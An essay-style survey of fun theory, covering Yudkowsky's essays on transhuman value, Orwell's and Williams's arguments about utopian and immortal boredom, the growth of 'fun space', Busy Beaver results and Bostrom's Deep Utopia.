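# Fun Theory and the Extrapolation of Human Enjoyment into Transhuman Value

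## What fun theory is and the question it tries to answer

Fun theory is the study of what would make life worth living once poverty, danger and early death no longer shape it. The name comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and rationality, who sketched the subject in 2002 and set it out in a series of essays in 2008 and 2009. It concerns people who live very long, perhaps without limit, and can redesign their surroundings, their bodies and eventually their minds. An early version of the *Fun Theory* wiki entry on LessWrong, the discussion site that hosts the essays, describes fun as the opposite of boredom, which is closer to Yudkowsky's meaning than amusement is.

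Fun theory addresses an old problem, which is that imagined heavens and utopias tend to sound dull. Some readers conclude that if nobody can describe an easier or much longer life that anyone would want, perhaps such a life isn't worth having. In his guide to the fun theory essays, Yudkowsky complains that conservatives routinely treat the prospect of endless boredom as a knockdown argument against extending lifespans, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later) and transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond present human limits. Bernard Williams makes a serious philosophical version of the argument, claiming that an endless life must become tedious.

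### Orwell's complaint

George Orwell made the literary case in December 1943, writing in the left-wing weekly *Tribune* under the pseudonym John Freeman. The essay is titled *Can Socialists be Happy?* in The Orwell Foundation's *Essays and other works*, but Yudkowsky cites it as *Why Socialists Don't Believe in Fun*.

Orwell starts with Dickens because the Cratchit family do seem to enjoy their Christmas dinner. He thinks they are happy because they have enough to eat for once, and because Christmas comes only once a year. He then turns to writers' failed attempts to portray happiness. H. G. Wells imagined futures without the evils that Orwell also wanted to abolish, but Orwell doubts that anyone wants to live in them. Swift's Houyhnhnms, the rational horses of *Gulliver's Travels*, avoid quarrels and passion and appear rather glad to die. Orwell thinks the Christian heaven, as writers usually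 portray it, would attract nobody.

Orwell's explanation is that people picture happiness as relief. He compares the inventors of utopias to a man with toothache who thinks that happiness consists in not having toothache. Heaven was a place of rest, paved with gold, because the people who imagined it were overworked and poor. Medieval songs about spring were cheerful because spring meant fresh meat after months of salt pork. If the relief is permanent, it loses the contrast that made it enjoyable.

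Orwell runs two claims together. The first is that writers can't describe happiness except by contrast, and the second is that happiness is only relief from something. He says people cannot describe happiness, "nor perhaps" imagine it, without contrast, and nearly all of his evidence is books. Books can support the claim about writers, but they are much weaker evidence for the claim about happiness. That second claim would defeat fun theory if it were true, because a life without want would have nothing left to be relieved from. Ordinary experience also counts against it, since somebody absorbed in learning an instrument isn't obviously recovering from anything.

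Orwell's last sentence suggests a different diagnosis. He says Swift leaves the reader feeling that the filthy Yahoos had more possibility of development than the enlightened horses. If that's right, the trouble with the Houyhnhnms is their lack of room to develop, not their comfort. Orwell didn't pursue this idea. He concluded that the real aim of socialism was human brotherhood, with happiness at best a by-product, and that detailed prophecy, which Yudkowsky later took up, was not the socialist's business.

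### Yudkowsky's diagnosis

*Prolegomena to a Theory of Fun* (17 December 2008) opens the series with an account of why utopias go wrong. Its LessWrong summary lists two main errors.

One mistake in imagining a utopia is to picture the moment of hearing the good news. "You'll never have to work again" sounds wonderful to an exhausted peasant, but Yudkowsky (2009) writes in *31 Laws of Fun* that it might not be so much fun two months later (ten years later, in the summary of the *Prolegomena*). Psychologists call this hedonic adaptation, the tendency of happiness to drift back towards its earlier level after good or bad events. It is therefore better to picture an ordinary day in the life of someone who has lived there for a while.

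The other error is to fill the future with things people think they ought to enjoy. Yudkowsky's example is singing hymns, which doesn't sound like endless fun, but nobody can point this out because believers are supposed to enjoy worship. A commenter on *31 Laws of Fun*, a former Bible college student, objected that the closing chapters of Revelation, the fullest description of heaven in the Bible, don't mention eternal hymn-singing. The commenter is probably right, but Yudkowsky's point depends only on the popular picture of heaven, as another commenter replied.

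This explains why people write dull utopias, but it doesn't show that a better one exists, because a typical day in *any* utopia might turn out dreary. Yudkowsky needs a positive account to show that. The *Prolegomena* argues that people are entitled to look for such an account because human values have no supernatural source, so no outside authority can rule that the future must not be fun.

Yudkowsky had already given another reason why a utopia that is dull to read about might not be dull to live in, in his earlier essay *Singularity Fun Theory* (2002). He argued that human emotions are adapted to a hostile universe, so stories set in our world will make more emotional sense to present readers than stories about people who have adjusted to a safe one, whichever life is better to live. This is a fair reply to Orwell, but it also creates a problem for fun theory, which constantly relies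 on our reactions to descriptions of possible futures. If those reactions are poor evidence that a future would be bad, they are also poor evidence that it would be good.

### From the 2002 essay to the 31 laws

The "Singularity" in the 2002 title is the arrival of intelligence greater than human. Yudkowsky opens with worries about what comes after it. Will eternal life be boring? Does each small increase in fun require an enormous increase in intelligence? Would people have to remove their own dislike of repetition, so that they could happily spend a thousand years carving table legs? His answer is to keep people emotionally involved in an ever-expanding supply of new and complex problems. He used "fun space" to mean, roughly, the activities that a given mind finds neither trivial nor impossible and can still learn from. The term later entered academic use when Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2016),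 in *Artificial Fun*, tried to map which parts of fun space different kinds of mind could reach.

Yudkowsky is inconsistent about how much his recipe is supposed to establish. Near the beginning of the essay, he offers a sufficient condition for unproblematic fun and allows that other kinds may exist. He later calls the same condition "necessary and sufficient". By the end he returns to the modest version and says he only wants to show that at least one better way to exist is knowably possible. He should be held to the modest version, because it is enough to answer an argument from boredom. If the claim is that *every* very long life goes bad, a single good example refutes it. That example does not have to be the best life available or one that everybody would choose.

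He also admits that the whole discussion is "rather shaky" because it presumes that some part of the human mind's design stays in place indefinitely. He allows that if morality turned out to be objective, the concept of fun might miss the real problem, in which case the essay would be irrelevant.

That last reservation was gone by the time of the main series. The guide bases the arguments on a naturalistic view of ethics, in which the final appeal is to what people would want on reflection. GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, dates the first essays to a single week in December 2008. LessWrong's *The Fun Theory Sequence* lists 26 essays and describes them as "a concrete theory of transhuman values", where "transhuman" means belonging to life beyond present human limits. Yudkowsky published the guide on 25 January 2009 and *31 Laws of Fun* the next day. Later work has continued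 to address the question, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia*, which Astral Codex Ten discusses in its *Book Review*.

The 31 laws are advice for novelists and futurists, without the underlying theory. In many of them, Yudkowsky warns against a convenience. He wants drudgery cleared away, but hard and interesting work left in place. People should do things with their own hands and brains instead of pressing buttons that do things they understand less and less. More options don't always help, since an easy way around a challenge makes the challenge feel less real even to someone who refuses to take it. People shouldn't be given perfect artificial partners, because other minds are among the most complicated things anyone gets to deal with. Under other laws, a life should improve over time and form a coherent story. Yudkowsky is cautious about changing minds, and tells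 authors to see what they can do with the environment first. He leaves readers to work out how to satisfy all 31 laws at once.

Some of this is only advice about fiction. Yudkowsky says, for instance, that a story needs some pain, but he leaves open whether a real society should do without it. The laws don't always make this distinction clear, so readers have to work out for themselves which lives would be good to live and which would only be good to read about.

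### What the theory is for

*The Uses of Fun (Theory)*, which Yudkowsky published on 2 January 2009, sets out the project's purposes, and the guide that PeerInfinity copied also covers them. Fun theory should answer the boredom objection. It should also keep up motivation, because people who can't imagine a future worth living in may not work for one. It is also meant as a reply to theodicy, the attempt to justify God's permitting evil. By describing how a benevolent designer would arrange a world, even if that designer prized freedom and self-reliance, it should show that ours isn't arranged that way. Finally, it is supposed to show in detail that a good life has many ingredients, so an artificial intelligence with randomly picked goals would almost certainly produce a worthless future. Yudkowsky took this as a reason to build AI systems with precisely chosen goals.

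These uses don't all need the same evidence. One good example refutes the claim that every long life must be boring, but it doesn't show that most other futures would be worthless. To show that, Yudkowsky needs many of the ingredients to be close to indispensable, so that leaving one out ruins the result. This is a far stronger claim than any in the 2002 essay.

### Theories of well-being

Philosophers usually distinguish three kinds of theory about what makes a life go well for the person living it. Hedonists hold that only pleasure and the absence of pain count. Desire theorists hold that a life goes well when the person gets what they want, or what they would want under better conditions. Objective-list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them.

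Fun theory doesn't fit neatly into any of these. It ultimately rests on what people would want on reflection, as desire theory does, but its laws read like an objective list. Yudkowsky is not a simple hedonist, because in the 2002 essay he ranks directly switching on the brain's pleasure centre among the least enlightened things a person could do with unlimited power.

Something has instrumental value if people want it as a means to something else, and terminal value if they want it for its own sake. In a world where machines produce everything, people could give up hard work without loss if its value were only instrumental, but they would lose something if they also valued it for its own sake.

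### Three kinds of extrapolation

In fun theory, extrapolating means reasoning from what people enjoy or want now to what would be good for them if they had greater capacities or knowledge. People use the word for three quite different operations, and much of the confusion about fun theory comes from treating them as one.

The simplest approach is scaling up, or supplying more of what people already like. In Yudkowsky's food example, someone living in a virtual world could eat a million bags of potato chips without gaining weight, or eat every possible good meal. He thinks little of either plan because the possible meals run out and eating no longer comes with any accomplishment, as it did when people had to hunt or gather their food.

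Reattachment keeps the emotion but changes its object. The drive that now makes food rewarding could attach to a new sense, or to a class of problems much richer than flavour. This is the main idea of Yudkowsky's 2002 essay. He says the new object has to be complex enough to keep surprising the person, and the rewards should come throughout the task rather than in one burst at the end. He concedes that a drive to solve puzzles instead of eating is still arbitrary from a distant enough perspective, but argues that the human taste for fat is both arbitrary and repetitive.

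Idealisation starts from a person's judgement and extends it to what they would want if they knew more, thought clearly and were familiar with the options. Yudkowsky uses this sense in the guide, where he bases his arguments on what the reader, on reflection, would want "for yourself and others".

Idealisation is the most attractive of the three and the hardest to check. In *31 Laws of Fun*, Yudkowsky says that Benjamin Franklin, brought into our own time, would be delighted by some of it and horrified by other parts *because* the world has improved. One commenter asked how anybody knows that, since some things about the modern world may simply be horrifying and Franklin may be seeing them clearly. Another answered that terminal values have hardly changed since Franklin's day, and that progress has mostly meant lifting taboos that got in their way. Someone replied that the people who held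 those taboos probably counted them among their terminal values. These comments don't settle the question. Even if a better-informed Franklin would come to approve of the modern world, it would still be unclear whether he had discovered what he wanted all along or had become a different man with different wants.

### The argument in steps

The full case draws on Yudkowsky's essays and also on a separate argument of Bostrom's, that the values of posthumans could be ones we already hold. A posthuman is a being with at least one central capacity (healthy lifespan, cognition or emotion) far beyond what any present human can reach unaided. Put as a chain of premises, the case goes like this:

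1. There are enough activities with something still to teach to fill a very long life, and more of them open up as a mind grows.
2. A person can go on caring about such activities without sinking into tedium, and without changing so much that nothing of the original character is left.
3. Pleasure is part of a good life, and there could be far more of it than there is now, but it isn't the whole of a good life.
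4. Challenge and choice can keep their worth when nothing needs doing.
5. People can alter or redirect emotions that evolved for a dangerous world without destroying what made those emotions worth having.
6. Some of what would be good for posthumans answers to values that people hold today, even where nobody today can picture the activities involved.
7. What a person would want after idealisation is still, in the relevant sense, what *that person* wants.
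8. Someone who becomes posthuman can still be there afterwards to benefit.

Reasoning from what humans enjoy and want can identify at least one kind of life beyond present human limits that would be good and that people today have reason to want for themselves.

The consequences depend on which premise is false. If the last one is false, posthuman lives might still be excellent, which would be a reason to create posthumans but not a reason for anyone to become one. If the seventh is false, an idealised wish may be admirable but have no particular authority over the person whose wishes it was supposed to represent. The failure of the third might help, because if pleasure were all that made a life good, a very long good life would be much easier to arrange than Yudkowsky supposes, and most of the 31 laws would be irrelevant.

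## Is there enough novelty for a very long life?

The case for fun theory starts from the premise that someone living a very long life would not run out of things worth learning. Yudkowsky argues for this premise mainly in his 2008 essay *Complex Novelty*, which opens with a fictional character who has spent a long time carving table legs.

### Peer and the table legs

The character is Peer, a human mind running as software in Greg Egan's science fiction novel *Permutation City*, who can change what he enjoys. In the passage Yudkowsky quotes, Peer has carved 162,329 table legs and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000. Earlier, he had read all the higher mathematics in the library and added results of his own to group theory, the mathematics of symmetry. Before that, he had written more than 300 comic operas, and before those, he had studied the human brain for 67 years,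 until he was satisfied that he understood consciousness.

Yudkowsky finds this "utterly horrifying". Peer has rewired himself to love carving, and Yudkowsky thinks he might as well have rewired himself to love noughts and crosses. Carving the latest table leg also teaches him nothing he hadn't learned from the other 162,328. Yudkowsky takes the passage to imply that fun space is small, so that after a little group theory, some operas and the mystery of consciousness, a person has nothing left to do except carve table legs.

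Some commenters read the novel differently. Peer's exoself, the software that manages his mind, gives him new vocations at random intervals, so the table legs may have come after the mathematics by chance. A commenter who took a screen name from the character added that Peer thinks he has unlimited time and sees no value in exactly repeating an experience. For someone with those beliefs, sampling everything at random makes sense. The commenters seem to be right about Peer, who has odd tastes but hasn't obviously run out of mathematics, but Yudkowsky's question about the size of fun space is still a good one.

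### Learning uses up fun

Yudkowsky's example of a good problem is the Rubik's Cube. A newcomer has to discover that a fixed sequence of turns can swap a few pieces and leave nearly everything else alone. They may also discover parity, an odd-or-even property of the whole arrangement that no turn can change, so some arrangements are impossible to reach. As a child, Yudkowsky worked at a Cube on and off for months before he learned, with the help of a library book, that somebody had taken it apart and put it back together in an unsolvable position.

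Yudkowsky calls these ideas deep because they apply to many problems besides the Cube. For the same reason, a person can discover them only once, and Yudkowsky writes that learning "is fun, but it uses up fun". A second scrambled Cube may still be hard work, but the solver already has the method, and Yudkowsky doubts that even a four-dimensional version would teach anything as basic as parity. Variants can still hold surprises, but the surprises get smaller. One commenter returned to the puzzle after a couple of decades, with a Cube that had pictures on its faces, and found that a centre square sometimes ended up the wrong way round.

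Intelligence seems to make novelty run out faster, because a quick learner needs fewer examples to see the general lesson and so finishes with a class of problems sooner. Chimpanzees can spend a lifetime on tasks that would bore a human. Yudkowsky jokes that Peer should make himself stupid enough to find every table leg an exciting new challenge.

His serious answer is that a chimpanzee can't understand the Cube at all. As a mind becomes more capable, some problems become too easy to be interesting, but others that used to be impossible become merely very hard. The same thing happens within a single life, since someone who has solved the Cube will find it easier to invent group theory. Fun space therefore grows if problems come within reach faster than they become trivial.

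### How fast fun space grows

In 2002 Yudkowsky conjectured that fun space grows exponentially with a linear increase in intelligence. His evidence was the step from apes to humans, which seems to have opened up more problems than it made boring. The number of possible problems does grow exponentially with the length of the description allowed, as he noted, but most of them are trivial or hopeless. He admitted he didn't have the mathematics to show that the comprehensible or enjoyable ones grow the same way.

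Yudkowsky requires much less in *Complex Novelty*. He accepts that fun space must be smaller than the set of problems a brain can represent, partly because many different problems teach the same lesson. But he thinks that even if fun space grew only as N², rather than 2ᴺ, where N measures the size of the mind, there would still be "way more fun than you can handle". People would want to move on to a larger mind after exploring only a tiny fraction of what the old one could enjoy. Yudkowsky, who likes to kill every monster in a computer game before he leaves the level, thinks leaving so much unexplored is as much tragedy as an improved existence could need.

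A comparison of two species is weak evidence for any particular rate of growth. Humans have more ways to enjoy themselves than chimpanzees partly because they have inherited libraries and musical instruments. Ziesche and Yampolskiy observe that the fun available to humans has increased through history as technology brought new experiences and more free time. Brains have hardly changed over that period, so accumulated culture may explain much of the growth that Yudkowsky credits to intelligence. This makes the comparison with chimpanzees a poor guide to what a bigger brain would add, though it doesn't undermine his conclusion, because culture can keep accumulating.

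### How much growth is enough?

Yudkowsky's N² claim doesn't account for how quickly a mind uses up the novelty available to it. A hypothetical example, not taken from Yudkowsky and with arbitrary numbers, shows why this matters.

Suppose that fun space contains N² items, and that a mind of size N₀ has already used everything open to it. If it uses c new items a year, it will have used N₀² + ct items after t years. To keep going it must have grown to

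N = √(N₀² + ct).

With N₀ = 100 and c = 1,000, N must reach about 1,005 after 1,000 years. The mind has to grow by about 5 units in the first year, but by only half a unit a year at the end. On these assumptions Yudkowsky is right, and very modest growth prevents boredom.

These assumptions are generous, though, because they imply that a mind ten times larger learns no faster, while Yudkowsky says that smarter minds do learn faster. New items come within reach at a rate of 2N × dN/dt, so the mind must grow by c/(2N) units a year. If c rises in proportion to N, the mind must grow by a constant number of units a year. If c rises in proportion to N², it must grow by a constant percentage a year, which is exponential growth. The table starts each case at N = 100 and 1,000 items a year. Its last column shows when the mind would run out of new items if N could not rise above a million.

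| Items used each year | Growth needed | N after 1,000 years, with no ceiling | Time to run out, with a ceiling of 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at every size | Slower and slower | About 1,005 | About 1 billion years |
| 10N | 5 units a year | 5,100 | About 200,000 years |
| N²/10 | About 5% a year | About 5 × 10²³ | About 184 years |

The conclusion therefore depends on the ratio of fun space to learning speed, not just on fun space growing like N². If learning speeds up as much as fun space grows, a larger mind exhausts its fun space in the same number of years as a smaller one. The 2002 conjecture would help a great deal. If every extra unit of N multiplied fun space by the same factor, even a mind whose learning kept pace with fun space would need to grow by only a fixed amount each year. Yudkowsky couldn't prove this conjecture.

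He suspects that the best rate of growth would depend on how fast a mind can absorb new knowledge without swamping itself in disconnected memories, which gives him a possible reply. If absorbing knowledge gets harder as a mind gets larger, learning may fall behind the supply of new things to learn, and the first two rows of the table would be better guides than the third. This is a reasonable guess, but there are no minds large enough to test it on yet.

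A physical ceiling on N is harder to get around because it makes the supply of novelty finite on any of these assumptions. Yudkowsky doesn't think there should be a limit to what a large enough, well-designed mind could understand, but a larger mind needs more hardware. The commenter named after Peer says that, in the novel's last chapter, Peer learns that his own computing resources are finite. Another commenter pointed out that a digital brain with a fixed number of bits must eventually run out of new things to record. A ceiling rules out endless novelty, but a finite supply could still keep a life interesting for a billion years.

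Forgetting would make even a small supply of novelty last. In the example, a mind of size 100 that forgot each item after ten years could repeat its 10,000 items forever. One commenter liked this idea and proposed deleting some memories and living in a simulation of the 21st century. Astral Codex Ten suggests spending a century as Napoleon with only a vague memory of one's past existence, or none. Each round would feel new, but the person would never learn more than the first round had taught them, so they would miss the improvement over time that Yudkowsky also wants from a good life.

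### The Busy Beaver argument

Yudkowsky also looks to the theory of computation for a reason to think that deep insights never run out, however large a mind becomes. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a short table of rules. If every machine with N internal states and two symbols is started on a blank tape, some eventually stop and others run forever. The Busy Beaver number BB(N) is the most steps that any of the stopping machines takes.

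No program can compute BB(N) for every N. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine whether a machine ever stops, and such a program would provide one, because anyone could run the machine for BB(N) steps and check whether it was still going. BB(N) also grows faster than any computable function. Yudkowsky takes this to suggest that each new champion does something new and interesting. With infinite time, an observer would see every champion stop but could never be certain that no slower machine was still running. He thinks that in this limit there is something like an endless sequence of learnable insights that nobody could derive from the earlier ones or sum up in a general rule.

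He calls the argument suggestive rather than conclusive. It relies on loose analogy, he distrusts appeals to Gödel's theorems in debate, and it requires an amount of time that exists only in universes like Egan's.

Yudkowsky's Busy Beaver figures are now out of date. By 2008 mathematicians had proved the first four values, 1, 6, 21 and 107, and believed that the fifth was 47,176,870. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, proved that value using software that checks every step of the proof. Allen Brady, who had proved the fourth value, predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the fifth. For the sixth value, Yudkowsky gave a lower bound of about 2.5 × 10²⁸⁷⁹, which fits on one sheet of paper when written out in full. The latest lower bound in BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* is roughly 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8, found in June 2025 by a pseudonymous contributor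 called mxdys.

Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025) explains the arrows. 10↑↑3 is a tower of three tens, each the exponent of the one below it, or a 1 followed by 10 billion zeros. 10↑↑4 has far more digits than the universe has atoms. Reaching the new bound takes three towers of tens. The first is eight tens high, the value of the first is the height of the second, and the value of the second is the height of the third.

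The proof of the fifth value also lets anyone check Yudkowsky's idea against real machines. Blanchard and colleagues had to determine whether each of 181,385,789 machines stops. They settled nearly all of them with deciders, programs that recognise a whole family of machines and prove whether its members stop, so these machines were in effect as repetitive as table legs. An improved version of a 2003 technique settled more than 99.87% of the machines that didn't fall into simple loops. Only 13 machines, or about one in 14 million, needed proofs of their own.

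Those 13 are strange. One behaves chaotically for more than 10⁵¹ steps before it settles into a loop, and another counts in a number system based on the Fibonacci sequence. The next size up has roughly 33 billion six-state machines. When Blanchard and colleagues wrote, about 2,000 of these had already needed individual proofs, and some 1,200 were still unsolved. Exceptions are about as rare as before, but there are thousands of them instead of 13, which is roughly what Yudkowsky would hope for.

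The thousands of exceptions may not each need a separate insight, however. Whether one six-state machine, Antihydra, ever stops depends on a sequence that starts at 8, with each number one and a half times the last, rounded down: 8, 12, 18, 27, 40 and so on. Antihydra stops only if the odd numbers in the sequence ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. It almost certainly never stops, but nobody has proved it, and the question resembles the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about a similar rule. BusyBeaverWiki describes several other hard machines as similar to Antihydra and lists one family of 16 related machines.

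A Google DeepMind and Cambridge system recently found and proved rules for 11 six-state machines that nobody had documented before. According to the Russian report *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности для 11 машин* (2026), these rules resemble the Collatz problem. This resemblance is weak evidence that the machines repeat themselves, because the researchers built the system to look for such patterns. The rules describe many of a machine's steps at once, but they don't show whether any of the 11 ever stops.

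Turing's theorem firmly supports a narrower conclusion than Yudkowsky's. No reliable procedure can decide for every machine whether it halts, so whatever methods a mind has, there will be some problem they can't solve. In the 2002 essay Yudkowsky worried that a very clever mind might generalise so well that every problem looked the same, and the theorem shows that this can't happen completely. It doesn't guarantee that the mind could ever learn the missing method. Blanchard and colleagues note, for instance, that the usual axioms of set theory can't settle the Busy Beaver value for machines with 748 states. Somebody who watches a machine stop after an immense number of steps may still not know why it stopped.

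### Why bother with another theorem?

Even if new theorems never run out, they may not be worth having. One commenter on *Complex Novelty* couldn't see why solving "the n-th random irrelevant mathematical problem" was any better than making the nth table leg. Another argued that every problem belongs to the class of problems, so problem 162,329 must eventually seem as dull as table leg 162,329. The first argument is much better than the second, which is poor because grouping problems together doesn't give anybody a way to solve them.

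Novelty alone is easy to supply. The commenter named after Peer offered a "trivial proof" that a mind with infinite resources has infinite fun space: spend a year contemplating the number 1, then a year on the number 2, and so on. Every year would be different, but it's hard to imagine wanting such a life. Yudkowsky can reject it because contemplating the next number teaches nothing new. A random theorem is harder for him to reject, since it might teach something and still leave a person wondering why they should care. He concedes that studying slightly larger Turing machines until the end of time may not sound like an adventure, and says he has dealt with only one dimension of fun space. In 2002 he had made emotional involvement part of the recipe, and he needs it to meet the objection about theorems.

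Some people do care about these theorems. Most of the contributors to the Busy Beaver proof had no academic post, and about 100 people a month were active in its online discussions when Blanchard and colleagues wrote. One contributor, known as Racheline, told Quanta Magazine that fun is the most valid reason to do mathematics and that "There will always be something new to do." The contributors' enthusiasm shows that a useless problem can absorb people for years. But they are a self-selected group working together on a well-known problem, so a solitary immortal might not feel the same.

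Other commenters doubted that fun has to involve this much novelty. One asked whether a professional golfer's perfect world would be a game with a small hole an astronomical distance away. A game designer answered that theorists of game design often reduce fun to learning, and that mathematics can stand in for any complex system a person might learn about. Another commenter mentioned a mathematics professor who had made many bows and still enjoyed making them. Yudkowsky had said that he might carve one table leg if it taught him something, and somebody replied, "Not even four, so that you could then make a table?" The objection is fair, because much ordinary pleasure comes from doing familiar things well, and *Complex Novelty* barely addresses it.

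### If insights can be copied

A commenter argued that if people could copy insights directly from one brain to another, discovery would be fun only when the insight was new to everybody. This is because copying a known insight would take no effort, and working it out slowly while pretending the fast way didn't exist would be no real victory. The commenter doubted that the universe holds enough natural problems for everyone, as opposed to problems invented just to provide a challenge.

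Suppose, in the invented example, that a billion minds share the same fun space and each uses 1,000 items a year. If people had to be first, so that an item was spent once anyone had used it, this population would use up novelty a billion times faster than one person does. After 1,000 years, N would have to reach about 32 million, compared with 1,005 for a single mind.

People don't generally have to be the first to solve a problem to enjoy it, though. Thousands of others had solved the Rubik's Cube before most of its fans picked one up. With copying, however, a shortcut would always be available, and Yudkowsky accepts elsewhere that a shortcut can make a challenge feel less real. Hammerton (2024), reviewing Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, says that Bostrom also takes the possibility seriously and devotes a five-page handout to the prospects of editing knowledge and skills directly into the brain,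 which would make study pointless. Copying therefore threatens the value of effort more than the supply of things to understand. Somebody who received all of group theory in an afternoon could still think about it, and might be ready for questions that would otherwise have been years away.

### Mapping minds to fun

Ziesche and Yampolskiy try to formalize the question of supply. They define a function, fun(x, y), where x is a mind and y is a piece of information, both strings of symbols. The function is true if the mind can turn the information into knowledge and at least one of two conditions holds: the mind has never done so with that string before ("novelty fun"), or it enjoys the process whether or not the result is new ("process fun").

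A biologist who finds a new species of beetle by her usual methods has novelty fun. Euler could only have had process fun when he found a new proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, because he already knew Euclid's proof from about 2,000 years before. Watching a first 3D film can provide both kinds of fun, while washing the dishes normally provides neither. This distinction also explains the bow-maker better than *Complex Novelty* does. Since the function depends on the mind as well as the information, the account doesn't require golfers to enjoy Turing machines.

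Ziesche and Yampolskiy then ask whether fun space is infinite, meaning that the function is true for infinitely many strings. They say they can't prove that it is. There are infinitely many strings, but the function might be true for only finitely many of them, and they think some human minds almost certainly don't have infinite fun available. They are more hopeful about enhanced minds. Old challenges might become too simple to provide process fun, but a longer life, greater intelligence and new senses should bring plenty of novelty fun.

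Ziesche and Yampolskiy say that many novelties are boring, but their formula counts *any* accessible new string as fun. No two pieces of wood have exactly the same grain, so Peer's next table leg would qualify. The formula also treats each string separately, whereas Yudkowsky's main point about the Rubik's Cube is that solving one leaves less fun in the others. To fix the definition, they would need to add a condition about how much the mind can still learn from the string, and the infinite number of strings would then give little assurance that fun won't run out.

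Another case is a mind rewired so that it can't get bored, which would find uninterrupted dishwashing continuously fun. Such a mind, which Peer partly resembles, can't run out of fun space, but only because the idea of running out no longer applies to it.

### Bostrom on interestingness

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) imagines a "solved world" in which no practical task requires human effort and human nature is fully malleable. He worries, among other things, that life there might not stay interesting. Astral Codex Ten reports that he is unsure whether someone who lived for a billion years would exhaust all possible art, including anything machines could create. If that happened, he suggests, people could alter their standards of interestingness a little and learn to appreciate finer and finer distinctions.

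A person who keeps refining their taste may one day be fascinated by the difference between two table legs, which is uncomfortably close to what Peer did. Bostrom could reply that the connoisseur is at least responding to something that is there, while Peer would be happy whatever the wood was like. That is a real difference, but it shrinks as the distinctions the connoisseur notices get finer.

Bostrom also suggests relying less on novelty. A person might exhaust their interest in Shakespeare after a few decades of study, but the pleasure of a cup of tea renews itself. He says the 162,330th cup, drunk on someone's 200th birthday, may be worth no less than one they drank a century earlier. The number is almost certainly a deliberate reference to Peer's table legs, since it is one more than their total. It works out to a little over two cups a day, which many people already drink without any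 rewiring.

Bostrom also points out that novelty declines long before anyone nears the limits of fun space. He says nothing in his lectures will be as interesting to his listeners as the toy xylophone they received when they turned one. Adults learn more than babies in absolute terms, but far less in proportion to what they already know. The first row of the table shows the same decline, with N growing by about 5% in the first year and only about 0.05% in the thousandth. If people care about proportional growth, a steady supply of new items won't satisfy them, and they would need to grow exponentially just to keep the proportional rate constant. Bostrom thinks the decline is bearable. People may miss childhood for reasons other than its novelty, such as having had someone to look after them.

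He argues that even a life that had stopped developing could be like a living kaleidoscope, with fixed rules and endlessly changing patterns. Such a life might be lovely to look at, but by Yudkowsky's standards it would offer variety without much learning, since anybody who understood the rules would know roughly what to expect.

One review on GreaterWrong says that Bostrom spends many pages on whether long lives and astronomical populations would exhaust the opportunities to be interesting, and that they left the reviewer confused about which kind of interestingness to value. Hammerton complains more generally that Bostrom suggests the pleasures of utopia might make up for what it lacks but never explains how to weigh one good against another. That weighing greatly affects how much novelty a long life needs. The arithmetic of fun space is a serious constraint if a life needs a steady supply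 of deep insights, but a person could get by on far fewer discoveries if tea, walks and old friends can provide most of what makes life good, and the person doesn't tire of them.

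## Boredom, and whether an endless life must become tedious

Bernard Williams thought that anyone who lived long enough would tire of everything, including old friends. His essay *The Makropulos Case* (1973) takes its name from a Karel Čapek play about Elina Makropulos, whose father, a sixteenth-century court physician, tested an elixir of life on her. Three hundred years later she is a celebrated singer who finds everything joyless and says that singing and silence are the same in the end. She refuses another dose and dies.

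Williams says Elina Makropulos is 342 and has been 42, his own age when he gave the lecture, for three centuries. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014), in *Immortality and Boredom*, pass on a correction that in the play she is 337 and looks thirty-odd. More importantly, Williams's only example of a very long life comes from a play, much as Orwell's evidence about happiness came from books, so his argument has to work without her.

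### Williams's dilemma

Williams thought death was usually a misfortune, because it stops people from getting what they want. But many wants are conditional on being alive. Someone in pain, for example, may want medicine while also wishing to die. Gorman, in *Williams and the Desirability of Body-Bound Immortality Revisited* (2016), gives the example of wanting to dress youthfully in one's nineties, which isn't a reason to live that long.

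What Williams calls a categorical desire gives a person a reason to go on living, as wanting to bring up a child or see the world can. Williams argues that anyone who seriously considers suicide and decides against it must have some desire of this kind, however vague. Most people have many and could lose one or two without losing the will to live. He doubts that a bare wish to stay alive could by itself give someone a reason to go on living.

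Suppose someone with such desires is deciding whether to drink the elixir. If her character stays roughly fixed, only so many kinds of thing can happen to her and mean something to her. Eventually they will all have happened, and she will be bored. If her character changes enough to keep opening up new interests, she may escape boredom, but Williams says the life on offer must also hold out some hope for the desires she has now. She has little reason to drink if the person she becomes will be enthralled by things that leave her indifferent today.

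The first half of the dilemma concerns tedium. The second half allows that the later life might be fascinating and denies only that she has reason to want it. (Whether the later woman would still be the same person is a further problem, about personal identity.)

The philosopher Aaron Smuts objects that ordinary lives already consist of overlapping desires that change over time. Williams partly concedes this in a later essay, where he says that a future outside someone's present interests might interest them again if they could see the series of changes leading there. This greatly weakens the second half of his argument. A twenty-year-old who has no interest in gardening, for example, can usually understand how people come to enjoy it by seventy. Williams's argument still applies to sudden changes, and perhaps to a series of changes too long for anyone to follow from the beginning.

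Gorman's reconstruction of the first half goes roughly like this:

1. A person can exhaust any one categorical desire in a finite time.
2. Each person's character puts only a finite number of categorical desires within reach.
3. Anyone who keeps pursuing them will therefore run out.
4. Someone who has run out will be permanently and intolerably bored, with no reason to go on.

The second premise could be true even if the world never ran out of interesting things, since people can't take a real interest in something merely because they need an interest. A passenger may want to find seat 24B because she wants to get to London, but finding the seat doesn't give her a reason to live. Likewise, learning Japanese wouldn't give a reason to live to someone who took it up only to avoid eternal boredom. Gorman connects this with Williams's idea of alienation, in which a person acts on projects that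 don't come from anything they care about.

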